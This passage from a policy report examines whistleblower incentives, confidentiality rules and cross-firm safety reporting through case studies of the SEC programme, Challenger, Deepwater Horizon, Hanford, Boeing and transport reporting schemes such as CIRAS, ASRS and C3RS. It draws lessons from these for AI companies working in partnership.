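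Money could plausibly explain that gap, but health care differs in other ways. For example, many employees handle the records that billing fraud leaves, whereas a finance director can alter a company's accounts with the help of two or three people. The money also has to make up for the risk of retaliation. In the study, 82% of the employees whose names became known said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their jobs.

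Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found stronger evidence in a 2021 study of whistleblower lawsuits under the same act. They compared similar cases under stronger and weaker incentives, using federal appeals court decisions that made rewards more attractive in some parts of the country. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the suits and settled a larger share. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with worthless claims, both shares should have fallen.

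Reducing what workers lose when their employer retaliates may work too. In another study, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with regulators after US states raised unemployment benefits. Workplace safety is closer to AI safety than accounting fraud is, and workers didn't have to win a case to receive the benefits. In the volunteer's dilemma, unemployment benefits lower the burden of reporting (c), while an award raises the reporter's own gain from it. A labeller living from one payment to the next might prefer three months' guaranteed income to a small chance of a million dollars in five years.

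Rewards could also prevent misconduct, since executives may behave better if any colleague could profit from exposing them. This is hard to measure because nobody records the frauds that people decided not to commit. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, whose 2022 study Platt cites, compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards under Dodd-Frank with companies that similar state laws already covered. They estimated that the new rewards reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. The estimate depends on fraud having followed the same trend in both groups before 2011, but the effect is large for a program that pays about 50 people a year.

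### Do rewards drain internal channels?

The available evidence does not support companies' fear that employees would stop using hotlines once the SEC offered them money, though there is less evidence than the program's supporters suggest. In 2010, Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello published a study based on interviews with 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies under the False Claims Act. Of the 22 insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the problem inside the company. In the study of hotline records described earlier, Stubben and Welch found no sign that firms with active hotlines had more reports to regulators.

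The SEC's figures probably understate the share of insiders who go to their company first, because those whose company fixed the problem have little reason to contact the SEC. Suppose 110 insiders each know of a fraud. Ten go straight to the SEC, and 100 tell their companies, which fix the problem in 70 cases and ignore the other 30. Those 30 insiders then go to the SEC. Of the 40 insiders the SEC hears from, 75% reported internally first, compared with 91% of all 110.

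Even if the true share is 91%, the awards could have drawn some reports away from internal channels, since the share might have been 97% without them. Testing this would require comparing internal reports before and after the program began, or between companies it covers and companies it doesn't. Records of award recipients don't allow either comparison. They leave out everyone whose tip didn't lead to an award, and recipients may be unusual in having kept documents, hired a lawyer or worked for a company that handled their complaint especially badly.

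### Contracts that discourage reports

Confidentiality agreements can deter people from reporting, even when a reward is available. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce such an agreement. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the SEC cited a fiscal 2023 case that ended in a $10 million penalty, then the largest for violating this rule alone. The SEC brought 11 actions under the rule in fiscal 2024, more than in any earlier year, which brought the total since the program began to 32. Its 2025 report does not mention the rule.

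The SEC can act against a contract that could silence employees without showing that it silenced anyone, and Law360 notes that the agency has done so in many cases. In 2024, seven companies paid more than $3 million in total over agreements that, among other things, made employees give up their right to a whistleblower award. The individual penalties ranged from $19,500 to about $1.4 million, amounts a large company might accept in exchange for several years of employees' silence.

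The rule also covers people who do not work for the company, which makes it more useful in a partnership than most employment law. J.P. Morgan Securities paid the largest penalty, $18 million, over settlements that allowed hundreds of clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact the agency themselves. GQG Partners paid $500,000, partly over confidentiality agreements with 12 job applicants.

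The rule became part of a dispute about AI in July 2024, when The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff seek the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, required them to waive whistleblower awards, and banned disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

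The SEC has fined other companies for terms like those in the complaint, and it has applied the rule to privately held firms. But the whistleblowers were worried about AI safety, and they had to make their case to a financial regulator under securities law. If they had won on every point, OpenAI's staff would have been free to tell the SEC about misleading statements to investors. The rule would not have helped a contract tester who wanted to warn a deployer, or the tutor engineer who wanted to send the developer six weeks of logs.

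Partner firms could copy the method by listing in their contracts the people anyone may always contact despite a confidentiality clause, such as the safety lead at each firm and the relevant regulators. They would need to give this right to everyone who signs, including subcontractors and job applicants, and say plainly that nobody has to ask permission.

### Paying for AI safety reports

The tutor engineer would probably get no award from the SEC. Leaving the filter off breaks the developer's terms, but it breaks securities law only if somebody misled investors about it. Even then, a small company's sanctions might never exceed the $1 million threshold for an award. By contrast, an employee who shows that a large developer exaggerated its revenue could earn several million dollars, even though the report wouldn't make anyone safer.

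The program's dependence on legal penalties is a basic limit on copying it for AI safety. The SEC can set a fair price for information because a court or the agency first decides that someone broke the law and then attaches a sum of money to the violation. Many AI safety concerns involve neither a clear violation nor a fine. If a filter is on but too weak for ten-year-olds, for example, there is no sum from which to calculate an award of 10% to 30%. New laws requiring AI companies to follow their published safety policies would create more violations to report, but most disagreements over risk would still not qualify.

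A fraud that continues for another four months usually costs investors more money, which the SEC may later recover, but the same delay with a dangerous model could cause harm that no payment can undo. The SEC's 120-day wait for compliance staff and outside auditors would therefore be unsuitable for AI, especially because their closest equivalents are safety testers and outside evaluators, whose job is to find hazards first. The SEC also refuses awards to people who already have a legal duty to report to it. If a law required individual safety staff to notify a regulator, a scheme with the same rule would exclude them from awards.

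An AI regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by paying fixed sums for confirmed hazards, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Software companies already do something similar with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, usually more for serious ones. The company pays within weeks or months and can fix the flaw without admitting fault. But bounties work best when the finder can demonstrate the problem. An engineer who thinks two companies are about to release something too early can't do that, and the only people able to judge the claim may be those who want the release.

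The program's record is also a poor guide to how often a similar program would succeed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, based on what happened after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed and new auditors looked closely at its former clients. Platt complains that the SEC does not release statistics comparing successful and unsuccessful tips, so a would-be whistleblower cannot tell whether documents, a lawyer or an inside position improves the odds. A new whistleblower program for AI could record this information from the start, along with how long it takes to act on each tip, which the SEC has no reason to track.

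## Accidents where warnings were lost between firms

Hotline and award records show how many warnings come in, but they rarely show what happened to a particular warning. After a disaster, official investigators can obtain emails and question people under oath, so they can sometimes trace a single warning hour by hour.

### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket made by the contractor Morton Thiokol. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and rubber stiffens in the cold. The evening before, with a forecast low of 22°F (−6°C), Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' advice.

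Contractors certified their own parts to NASA's project managers, who in the case of the boosters worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Above them were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, who was in charge of space flight at NASA. The warning got as far as Marshall:

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | A Marshall manager asks Thiokol whether the cold is a concern, and the question reaches engineers in Utah |
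| 5:45 p.m. | On a conference call, Thiokol's staff suggest waiting until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood of Marshall proposes telling Aldrich, but Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, does not |
| 8:45 p.m. | On a second call, Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, advises against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight |
| 10:30 p.m. | After objections from Marshall, Thiokol's staff leave the call to confer for half an hour |
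| 11:00 p.m. | Thiokol recommends launching. Reinartz asks whether anyone disagrees, and nobody answers |
| 11:30 p.m. | Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, phone Aldrich about other matters and do not mention the O-rings |
| 5:00 a.m. | Mulloy tells Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol raised a concern and then settled it |
| 9:00 a.m. | NASA's top shuttle managers discuss ice on the launch pad but apparently not the O-rings |

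Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said on the call that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's wishes. During the break, two Thiokol engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

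The commission concluded that Thiokol reversed its advice "to accommodate a major customer". Mason testified that Marshall's comments had not made much difference to him. Lund explained that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove it, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he said he had no data to do so. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that even if the engineers had proved that every seal would fail, they would have been wrong, since five of the six joints held.

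Nobody at Thiokol objected when Reinartz asked for disagreement, and Marshall's managers took this as consent. Boisjoly testified that he had had his say and that managers had a right to decide. But Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended. Marshall's managers told him it was not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice.

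That night, Mulloy did tell Aldrich that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, because written launch rules required managers to discuss the weather in the recovery area. No rule set a minimum temperature for the O-rings, so Mulloy treated that dispute as a matter for Marshall alone, though it involved a risk to the crew. The next morning, an inspection team measured about 8°F on the booster that later failed, but did not report it because there was no rule about surface temperatures either.

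Partner firms could avoid this with a rule that covers objections as well as known faults. If a qualified person at either firm objects to a release, whoever approves the release would receive the objection in that person's own words, even if the person's employer has since withdrawn it. Lucas saw only Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch. He testified that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed launching.

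NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint and created a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. It also set up a confidential reporting scheme that contractors' staff could use.

### When a risk comes to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that NASA and Thiokol had come to accept damaged O-rings over several years, through a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it and concluded that there was still a margin of safety. When a later flight came back with worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Nobody had to break a rule or hide anything. By the night of the call, Thiokol's evidence about the cold looked weak by the standards that both organisations normally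 used.

Much of the commission's own evidence fits this account. After a flight in 1985 showed erosion of a backup O-ring, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, but Mulloy waived it six times in a row. Marshall's booster project stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, so erosion no longer triggered the reports that would have reached Aldrich. Boisjoly had also accepted the joint for ordinary conditions and objected only to launching in conditions outside past experience. Even the link with cold was disputable, because soot had got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F.

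Mulloy defended the existing launch rules by saying that NASA had flown successfully with them 24 times. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row. If a company has released eight models without a serious accident, that is even weaker evidence that the ninth will be safe.

The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry and reviewed the commission's work, also put less weight on communication. It blamed several years of poor technical decisions by people at NASA and its contractors who knew about the joint. If the committee was right, a better reporting channel might have only brought the warning to someone who would have given the same answer as Marshall.

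Officials who never heard the warning disagreed. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission they would not have launched if they had known. But Thomas said this after seven people had died, and Lucas admitted that his answer drew on testimony he had heard that week.

Both explanations could be partly right. Aldrich had not taken part in Marshall's reviews of the joint the previous summer, so the damage may not have seemed routine to him, and he might have asked why the shuttle was flying with that joint. An escalation channel is most useful if it leads to someone who has not already accepted the risk. That is hard to arrange when the same few people from two firms have met every week for years.

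NASA's later history supports Vaughan. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and despite the reforms after Challenger, another group of managers had grown used to the danger and come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

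Companies that release a new model every few months could drift in the same way. In the homework tutor example, the tutor company might start treating the filter as optional after six weeks without a complaint. One precaution is to write down, before testing, which results would stop a release, and to let only someone outside the project change those criteria.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The blowout killed 11 people and injured 17. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of its crew, and Halliburton designed and pumped the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well.

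Halliburton had tested the cement mixture four times. A presidential commission's investigators tried to establish who had seen the results, and news reports by WBUR (2010) and the ABA Journal's *Halliburton Cement Used in BP Well Failed Three Tests, Panel Leader Says* describe what they found:

| Tests | Result | What BP had before the cement went in |
|---|---|---|
| Two in February | Unstable | One result, in an email of March 8 |
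| First in April | Unstable | Investigators found no evidence that BP had it |
| Second in April, with a modified procedure | Stable | Not the result, which even Halliburton may not have had in time |

Halliburton disputes this. It called the February tests preliminary and said it had told BP about the later ones. In a statement carried by gCaptain (2011), it accused the commission of selectively omitting information the company had provided.

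According to KUNC (2011), the commission found that Halliburton had done little to warn BP that the cement mixture was unstable. Even on that account, BP had a bad test result for six weeks and did nothing about it. A figure in an email is easy to overlook if the sender doesn't explain it or ask for a decision. Halliburton could assume that BP had read the data, and BP could assume that its cement specialists would speak up if something was wrong. A contract could address this by requiring the firm that runs a test to state whether the product passed, and requiring the recipient to reply before work continues.

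Halliburton did warn BP about another risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Tests warned of cement problems before well’s blowout* (2010) describes how Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton adviser, warned of gas flow if BP used fewer centralizers than he recommended. Centralizers hold the pipe in the middle of the well so that cement can surround it evenly. Gagliano calculated that the well needed 21, but BP used six. A BP engineer's email on the subject included the words "who cares, it's done, end of story", and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill opened its chapter on the blowout with that email.

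On the afternoon of the blowout, the crew had one more chance to discover that the cement had failed. They lowered the pressure in the well to see whether the cement would hold. The pressure in the drill pipe should have stayed at zero, but it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch after the third attempt to release it. The crew then watched a different line for 30 minutes, saw no pressure there, and decided with BP's leaders on the rig that the well had passed the test.

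KUNC reports that the commission blamed the people on the rig for not telling anyone onshore about the inconsistent results. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) examined a conversation that evening between one of BP's leaders on the rig and an engineer onshore. Someone onshore may therefore have heard about the readings without recognising them as a warning that called for action.

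BP had the authority to set the procedure, and it changed the plan for closing the well at least four times in the last nine days. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean had made several changes without first assessing the hazards. In 2008, BP drew up a scheme to divide responsibility for each safety barrier between itself and its contractors, but never put it into practice. AI partnerships could easily leave the same gap, for example if a contract requires "the parties" to monitor a model without naming anyone.

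The Oil Spill Commission concluded that better management at all three companies would "almost certainly" have prevented the Macondo blowout (McCoy, 2011, *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause*). The US government broke up the agency that had regulated offshore drilling. Rules issued in 2013 require operators to let anyone on a rig, including contractors' staff, stop work they believe is immediately dangerous, and to make clear who has the final say. Labellers and outside testers have no comparable power over a model release. Such a power would be harder to define because a dangerous model may look no different from a safe one.

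### Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington state stores more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste from making plutonium for weapons. The US Department of Energy hired Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass, and Bechtel hired URS as a subcontractor. Walter Tamosaitis, a URS manager, led a review of 28 technical issues. By October 2009, the only issue still open was how well the plant's tanks would mix the waste.

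Tamosaitis wanted until September 2010 to resolve the mixing issue, but Bechtel wanted to finish by the end of June, and the department had tied a fee to that deadline. Judge Korsmo (2014), in *Tamosaitis v. Bechtel National, Inc*, put the fee at about $5 million, while a federal court put it at $6 million. Korsmo added that Bechtel hoped closing the issue on time would persuade Congress to give the project another $50 million. When outside engineers found a flaw in the mixer tests, Tamosaitis agreed with them that more testing was needed, but Bechtel declared the issue closed on time.

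On July 1, Tamosaitis took a list of 50 concerns to a meeting that Bechtel hosted. He also emailed consultants on the project, hoping they would oppose the closure. Bechtel's project director wrote to a URS manager, "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." The manager replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day. URS took away his badge and phone, sent him off the site and later gave him a basement office and no staff to supervise.

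Tamosaitis then wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the department. The board interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. Its report, *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011), did not judge whether Bechtel and URS had retaliated, but it found that the project already knew about the technical issues in his letter and was tracking them. His concerns had reached people with authority, so a new hotline would have added little. He needed someone with no stake in the deadline who could decide whether the tests were good enough.

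The board concluded that Tamosaitis's colleagues had learned from his removal that they could lose their place on the project if they kept dissenting. Witnesses said that raising issues which added cost or delay would hurt a person's career. The department had a programme for employees' concerns, but one safety expert testified that staff did not use it and thought the people running it would "bury issues". Another part of the department had earlier investigated the plant's safety culture and found that most staff did not share such fears, but managers had escorted the staff to their interviews, which probably made the answers more favourable.

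Other findings at Hanford did fail to reach the customer. In July 2009, a Bechtel study estimated that radioactive particles would settle out of the air after an accident at 0.1 to 0.3 centimetres a second, while the department required the project to use 1.0 in its safety calculations. Particles that settle more slowly can travel further, so the required figure could understate the danger to people outside the site. Two senior department officials testified that nobody had shared the study with them. A consultant hired by the department reached the same result more than a year later.

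Tamosaitis's lawsuits show how hard it can be to hold a client responsible for retaliation. The state appeals court rejected his claim against Bechtel in July 2014 because he had lost no pay when URS moved him, even though his mental health had suffered. URS withheld his bonus in 2013 and dismissed him that October, but the court did not accept this as new evidence.

The federal case went better for Tamosaitis. URS argued that it had no choice, since its contract let Bechtel demand the removal of anyone it considered "incompetent, careless or otherwise objectionable". Judge Berzon rejected this argument in *Tamosaitis v. URS Inc* (2014). The court held that an employer who punishes a whistleblower to please a customer can be liable if it knows the customer's motive, and that a jury could read "otherwise objectionable" as covering poor work but not safety complaints. It dismissed the claims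 against the Department of Energy and URS's parent company because Tamosaitis had not properly named them in his complaint at least a year before suing.

URS's new owner, AECOM, settled with the whistleblower for $4.1 million in August 2015, five years after his removal. The Los Angeles Times (2015) called it one of the largest known payments to a whistleblower in the nuclear clean-up programme. URS did not admit liability, according to Global Construction Review. A less well-paid contractor might have had to settle sooner for much less.

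The ruling was made under a law that protects nuclear workers, so other employees can't count on the same result. But many service contracts have similar clauses that let a client remove a supplier's staff. Partner firms could amend these clauses to require the client to give written reasons, and to prevent the removal of anyone with an open safety concern until someone outside the project has reviewed the request.

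The Department of Energy accepted the board's recommendations within weeks. ENR (2015) credits Tamosaitis with convincing federal officials that the plant had major flaws, and says work on it stopped in 2012. The board was not satisfied until July 2019 that the department had dealt with the causes, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019).

### Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off, but nobody died. Spirit AeroSystems had built the fuselage, which arrived at Boeing's factory with damaged rivets. Boeing's staff opened the panel so that Spirit's workers could repair the rivets, and nobody put back the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

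Boeing's rules required a record whenever someone removed such a part, but nobody made one. The record would have prompted an inspection after the part was reinstalled. In its 2025 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) supervision. As far as the investigators could tell, nobody had warned managers. Spirit's workers needed the panel open but were not responsible for closing it, and the people who closed it had no record of the missing bolts. The tutor's filter could fail similarly if the developer's support staff asked the tutor company to switch it off for a test and neither firm recorded who would switch it back on.

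In February 2024, an expert group reported to the FAA on Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review after two earlier 737 MAX crashes, and the group had started work before the door panel blew out. It found that Boeing's senior managers and other staff had different views of the company's safety culture, and that employees doubted whether its reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. After the accident, the FAA limited how many 737 MAX aircraft Boeing could build. Boeing bought back most of Spirit in December 2025, which ended the handover between the two companies but does not by itself give employees a reason to trust Boeing's reporting systems.

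### The warnings that nobody investigates

Investigators know the outcome when they review a warning, and that affects how convincing it looks. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew the outcome of an event judged that outcome more likely than people who did not, and overestimated how well they would have predicted it. This is called hindsight bias. Thiokol's handwritten charts look much more convincing to someone who knows that the joint failed than they did to managers who had seen many other worries come to nothing.

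Hindsight can also make a warning seem more important than it was. Gagliano's advice about centralizers became one of the best-known parts of the Deepwater Horizon accident. After the blowout, Halliburton ran computer simulations which indicated that using 21 centralizers instead of six would have made little difference. Halliburton staff deleted the results on a manager's instructions, and in 2013 the company pleaded guilty to destroying evidence. Gagliano may still have been right to object, but the blowout might have happened even if BP had followed his advice.

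A bigger problem is that inquiries mostly follow disasters. Suppose companies make 1,000 release decisions, five of which will end in disaster unless someone intervenes. Staff warn against four of those five, and also against 96 of the 995 safe releases. Someone who investigated all five disasters would find an ignored warning in 80% of them and might conclude that managers should always listen. But only 4% of the 100 warnings were correct. If managers act on two of the four correct warnings, they prevent two disasters, and probably nobody writes a report about either.

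Even so, acting on every warning could make sense. In this example, a delay that prevents the disaster is worthwhile if it costs less than a twenty-fifth as much as the disaster. In its first call, Thiokol suggested a delay of only a few hours. Acting on a warning about an AI model could cost much more if it means cancelling a product, though a company could often delay or limit the release instead.

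The scope of an inquiry also affects where it places the blame. The Belfer Center criticised the Deepwater Horizon commission for barely examining what BP's board and senior managers had done. An inquiry that looks mainly at engineers and site managers tends to find communication failures among them, even if someone much more senior set the budget and the deadline.

Hanford is unusual because the safety board investigated a warning without waiting for an accident, so its findings about how managers treated dissent do not depend on hindsight. But the lack of an accident also makes it harder to tell whether Tamosaitis was right that the mixing problem needed more time, and the board did not settle that.

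Partner firms could collect the evidence that accident reports lack. For every serious objection to a release, including those that turn out to be mistaken, they could record what the objector expected to go wrong, what the firms decided and what happened over the following year. After 50 or so objections, they would have some idea of how often such warnings are correct and how much the firms lose by acting on them. The records would be less useful for releases the firms cancelled, because nobody would find out what those models would have done.

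## Reporting systems that cover several companies

Railways, airlines, nuclear plants and drug companies have long faced hazards that staff at one firm notice but only another firm can fix. Some of their solutions rely on a neutral organisation to pass on reports, while others rely on laws that require companies to do so.

### Britain's confidential rail service

CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service, takes safety concerns from transport workers in the UK and Ireland. It began in 1996 as a pilot scheme at the train operator ScotRail and went national after a fatal crash in 1999. CIRAS has around 2,000 member organisations, according to its *About us* page, including rail, bus and tram operators, ports and their suppliers. The rail industry's safety body owns it but does not run its operations or finances. Members pay an annual fee that depends on their turnover.

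Anyone who works for a CIRAS member can report a concern about another company. Membership spread to small suppliers partly because Network Rail, which manages Britain's main railway lines, decided in 2015 to make its subcontractors subscribe (Langer, Miles and Morris, 2017, *Mitigating Safety Risk Through Confidential Reporting*). Langer, Miles and Morris all worked for CIRAS.

Suppose a contractor's track worker thinks a train operator is dispatching trains unsafely from a station. The worker phones CIRAS or fills in a form, and an analyst interviews them about the cause, the risk and the outcome they want. The analyst then writes a report that leaves out the worker's name and job title and includes the location only if enough people work there.

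The train operator receives the report by email, with a deadline for its reply. CIRAS's *How to respond to a report* asks companies to describe their investigation, explain their reasoning and list any actions with dates. If the investigation will take longer than four weeks, the company should send a plan. The company must not try to find out who complained. CIRAS checks the quality of the reply and may send back questions. It then passes the reply to the worker, who can ask for more. CIRAS deletes the worker's details six months after closing the case.

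CIRAS relies mainly on persistence and does not investigate concerns itself or involve a regulator. Persistence can be enough when several companies share a problem. After one report about safety-critical radio communications at the Port of Felixstowe, two freight operators and the port authority agreed to add a radio channel. In another case, Network Rail and a train operator met to work out which of them was responsible for faults in staff accommodation at Bristol Temple Meads station, and nine faults were fixed.

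Most people who contact CIRAS have already raised the concern with their own company. The share was 76% in the 2011 to 2015 data that Langer and colleagues analysed, and CIRAS reported 69% for the year to March 2024. In the earlier data, 57% of those who had gone to their company called the response inadequate, 15% had received no response, and 24% said the company had answered adequately but had not acted on its answer. A reporting channel that closes a case once the company replies would miss that last group.

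According to CIRAS's *Here's what people told us about in 2024/25*, 84% of reports that year led to action, up from 73% the year before, and 92% of reporters said they would use the service again. Both are measures of an effective channel suggested earlier, and few other systems publish them. But CIRAS learns about the action by asking the company, and an action can be anything from a reminder to staff to a new signal.

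CIRAS receives few reports. For 2023/24, it lists 105 about possible accidents to individuals, 86 about possible major accidents and 29 about immediate effects on health. These add up to 220, which fits the percentages it published for that year, so the total is probably close to 220, or about one report for every nine members. In its first three years or so as a national scheme, CIRAS received over 2,500 reports and had 77,000 staff enrolled, according to its *Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System for the U.K. Rail Industry*. The drop may be because companies have become better at handling concerns themselves, or because fewer workers know that CIRAS exists.

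Langer and colleagues admit it is hard to say how many accidents the reports have prevented. CIRAS often tells companies about problems they already know about. Companies said a report had given them new information in only about a third of their feedback in 2023/24. In the other cases, the benefit was presumably that someone outside the company was waiting for an answer.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

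The US aviation reporting system was set up after one airline's safety warning didn't reach another. In 1974 a crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but six weeks later another airline's crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, then paid for a national reporting system and asked NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

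One case in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed it going in different directions. A report like this goes to NASA, where two analysts screen it within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details. If the hazard needs attention, they remove anything that could identify the reporter and send an alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it. In this case an FAA office confirmed the mismatch, told the Chicago control centre, and expected to have the charts corrected by October 5, 2023.

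NASA also returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof that they filed a report, and destroys the original. It can issue alerts about problems but cannot order anyone to fix them. One airport answered an alert about confusing taxiway markings by promising to repaint and enlarge them. Another replied that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions.

The returned slip is valuable because of a limited immunity. If the FAA finds that someone broke a rule, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence as long as:

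- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it by the end of the following week rather than leave it to a colleague. But the FAA's promise does not bind the pilot's employer, which could still discipline the pilot if it found out.

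NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports to the agency's aviation safety reporting system since 1976. The system now generally receives over 10,000 a month, some of them sent automatically from airlines' own reporting programmes. In February 2026 it received only 8,846, about 69% from pilots and 3% from mechanics. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or one for every 246 reports. Most of the other reports are useful mainly as data that researchers can search for patterns. The reports contributed to a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

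CIRAS probably receives fewer reports in a year than NASA does in a day. Immunity for people who report to NASA may be part of the reason, but NASA also wants to hear about every mistake, while CIRAS mostly hears from people whose company hasn't dealt with their concerns. NASA calls the number of accidents its system has prevented "unknowable".

### Close calls on US railways

NASA also receives reports for the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) funds. It began with a trial in 2007, and 24 railways had joined by August 2025, according to Kelley (2025). Each railway negotiates an agreement with its unions and the FRA. NASA explains that workers are protected from both employer discipline and regulatory enforcement for mistakes the agreement covers. This protection is broader than what pilots get because it also binds the employer.

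Suppose a train passes a stop signal, nobody is hurt, and the conductor reports it to NASA. NASA waits ten days to see whether anyone else reports the same event. If the account lacks detail, an analyst phones the conductor. NASA then removes identifying details and sends the report to a peer review team of workers, managers and an FRA inspector. The team looks for the underlying cause and proposes a remedy, which senior managers may have to approve.

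Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* that reports took 30 to 90 days to reach the review team. NASA holds every report for at least 30 days so that managers cannot easily connect it with whoever was on duty. For urgent hazards, NASA sends the railway a separate notice, which can take up to five days. Only 50% to 60% of reporters respond when NASA calls them back, perhaps partly because the call comes from an unknown number.

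Review teams also struggled to get problems fixed. They often needed help from other departments or senior managers, who wanted evidence of trends and costs that part-time team members could not produce. Of the remedies that railways reported, 43.5% were administrative, such as changed procedures, 27.2% were measures such as signs and job aids, and only 15.5% were engineering changes. Administrative changes are quicker to make, but they usually depend on people remembering them.

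Some workers reported events they thought the agreement covered, then faced discipline when the review team decided it did not. Colleagues who heard about this reported less, or left out details that could identify them. New technology made the problem worse, because automatic train control recorded speeding that managers would not have known about before. Railways then had to renegotiate what the agreements covered. AI companies log much of what their staff and systems do, so they would face from the start the same question of what to cover.

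### Evidence that close-call reporting prevents accidents

C3RS has better data on accidents than the other confidential systems. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, evaluated four pilot sites over 12 years. Derailments fell at three sites, injuries at one and disciplinary hearings at two, while safety culture improved at all four. At one site, derailments caused by human factors fell by 41%. At another, derailments were 30% lower and injuries 18% lower when people used the system heavily, but managers may also have cared most about safety during those periods.

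A later FRA analysis covering more railways found that accidents and incidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at railways that joined C3RS and by 3% over the same period at those that did not, according to CBS News' *Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*. C3RS may not account for all of that difference, because joining is voluntary and a railway willing to give up some of its power to discipline workers may be improving in other ways too. Multer and colleagues examined the FRA's data and found lower accident rates among members in some cases but not consistently over time, and they could not separate the effect of C3RS from that of other safety measures. The evidence that C3RS reduces accidents is therefore encouraging, but weaker than the 20% figure suggests.

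The largest US freight railways have never fully joined the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). In March 2023, after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio, they promised to join, but they called C3RS slow and no better than their own systems. They also worried about repeat offenders. Their trade group argued that aviation lets employers discipline workers who report the same violation more than once in five years, according to Fortune (2024). But under the FAA's rule for reports to NASA, pilots lose immunity because of an earlier enforcement finding, not earlier reports, so a pilot who has reported five mistakes and has no finding against them is still protected. Talks between the railways, unions and the Federal Railroad Administration ended in March 2025 without agreement. In February 2026 a union official was still urging the companies to join (Cassity 2026, *Class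 I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*).

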